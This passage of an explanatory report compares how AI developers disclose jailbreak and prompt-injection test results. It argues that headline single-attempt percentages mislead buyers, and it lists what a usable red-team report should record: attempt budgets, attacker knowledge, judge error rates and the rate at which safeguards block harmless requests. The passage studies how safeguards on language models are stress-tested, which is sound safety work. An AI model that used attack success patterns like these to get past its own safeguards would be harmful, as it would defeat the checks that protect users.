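| OpenAI | For jailbreaks, at several attack budgets; prompt injection scores reported as single percentages | Not published in early 2026 | October 2026, except for safeguards |
| Google | Not published | Not published | Early 2026 |
| Meta | No public 100-attempt rate for Llama 4 | Not compared | Mid-2026 |

The entry for OpenAI's jailbreak tests comes from 鲍, who reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted multi-turn attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. OpenAI has already released a successor, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Google's record is better than its row suggests, because its study of older Gemini models used adaptive attacks and reported how many queries they took. For Meta, Ulurmak and Kurban found a public single-attempt rate for Llama 4, but their sources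 include independent tests, so the figure may not have come from Meta.

Developers who disclose more can look worse. Anthropic's February figure of 78.6% attack success within 200 attempts at computer-use tasks looks alarming beside a competitor's defence score of 97%, but the competitor may have reported only one attempt, averaged over easier tasks. Anthropic's detailed tables also let outsiders see that two nearly identical tests gave different results, which they couldn't have seen from a single percentage. A buyer who ranks vendors by their headline numbers therefore rewards the ones that publish least. It would be fairer to ask each vendor for the same set of results and treat any missing result as unknown.

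### What a usable report contains

Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often could not correct a misleading comparison afterwards, because the researchers had not kept detailed enough records. A developer needs to plan for the following before the test begins:

- successful attempts, total attempts, broken goals and total goals, separately for each kind of task
- success rates at several numbers of attempts chosen in advance, and the rule for stopping
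- what the attacker knew, whether it learned from failures, and whether the developer had trained the model against it
- the exact model version, settings and safeguards, with results for the same attacks when the safeguards are off
- the definition of success, and how often the judge raises false alarms and misses successes on this particular system
- a margin of error based on separate goals or attacks, including when no attack succeeds
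- how often successful attacks work again
- how often the safeguards block harmless requests
- one row of results per attempt, with the text of working attacks withheld
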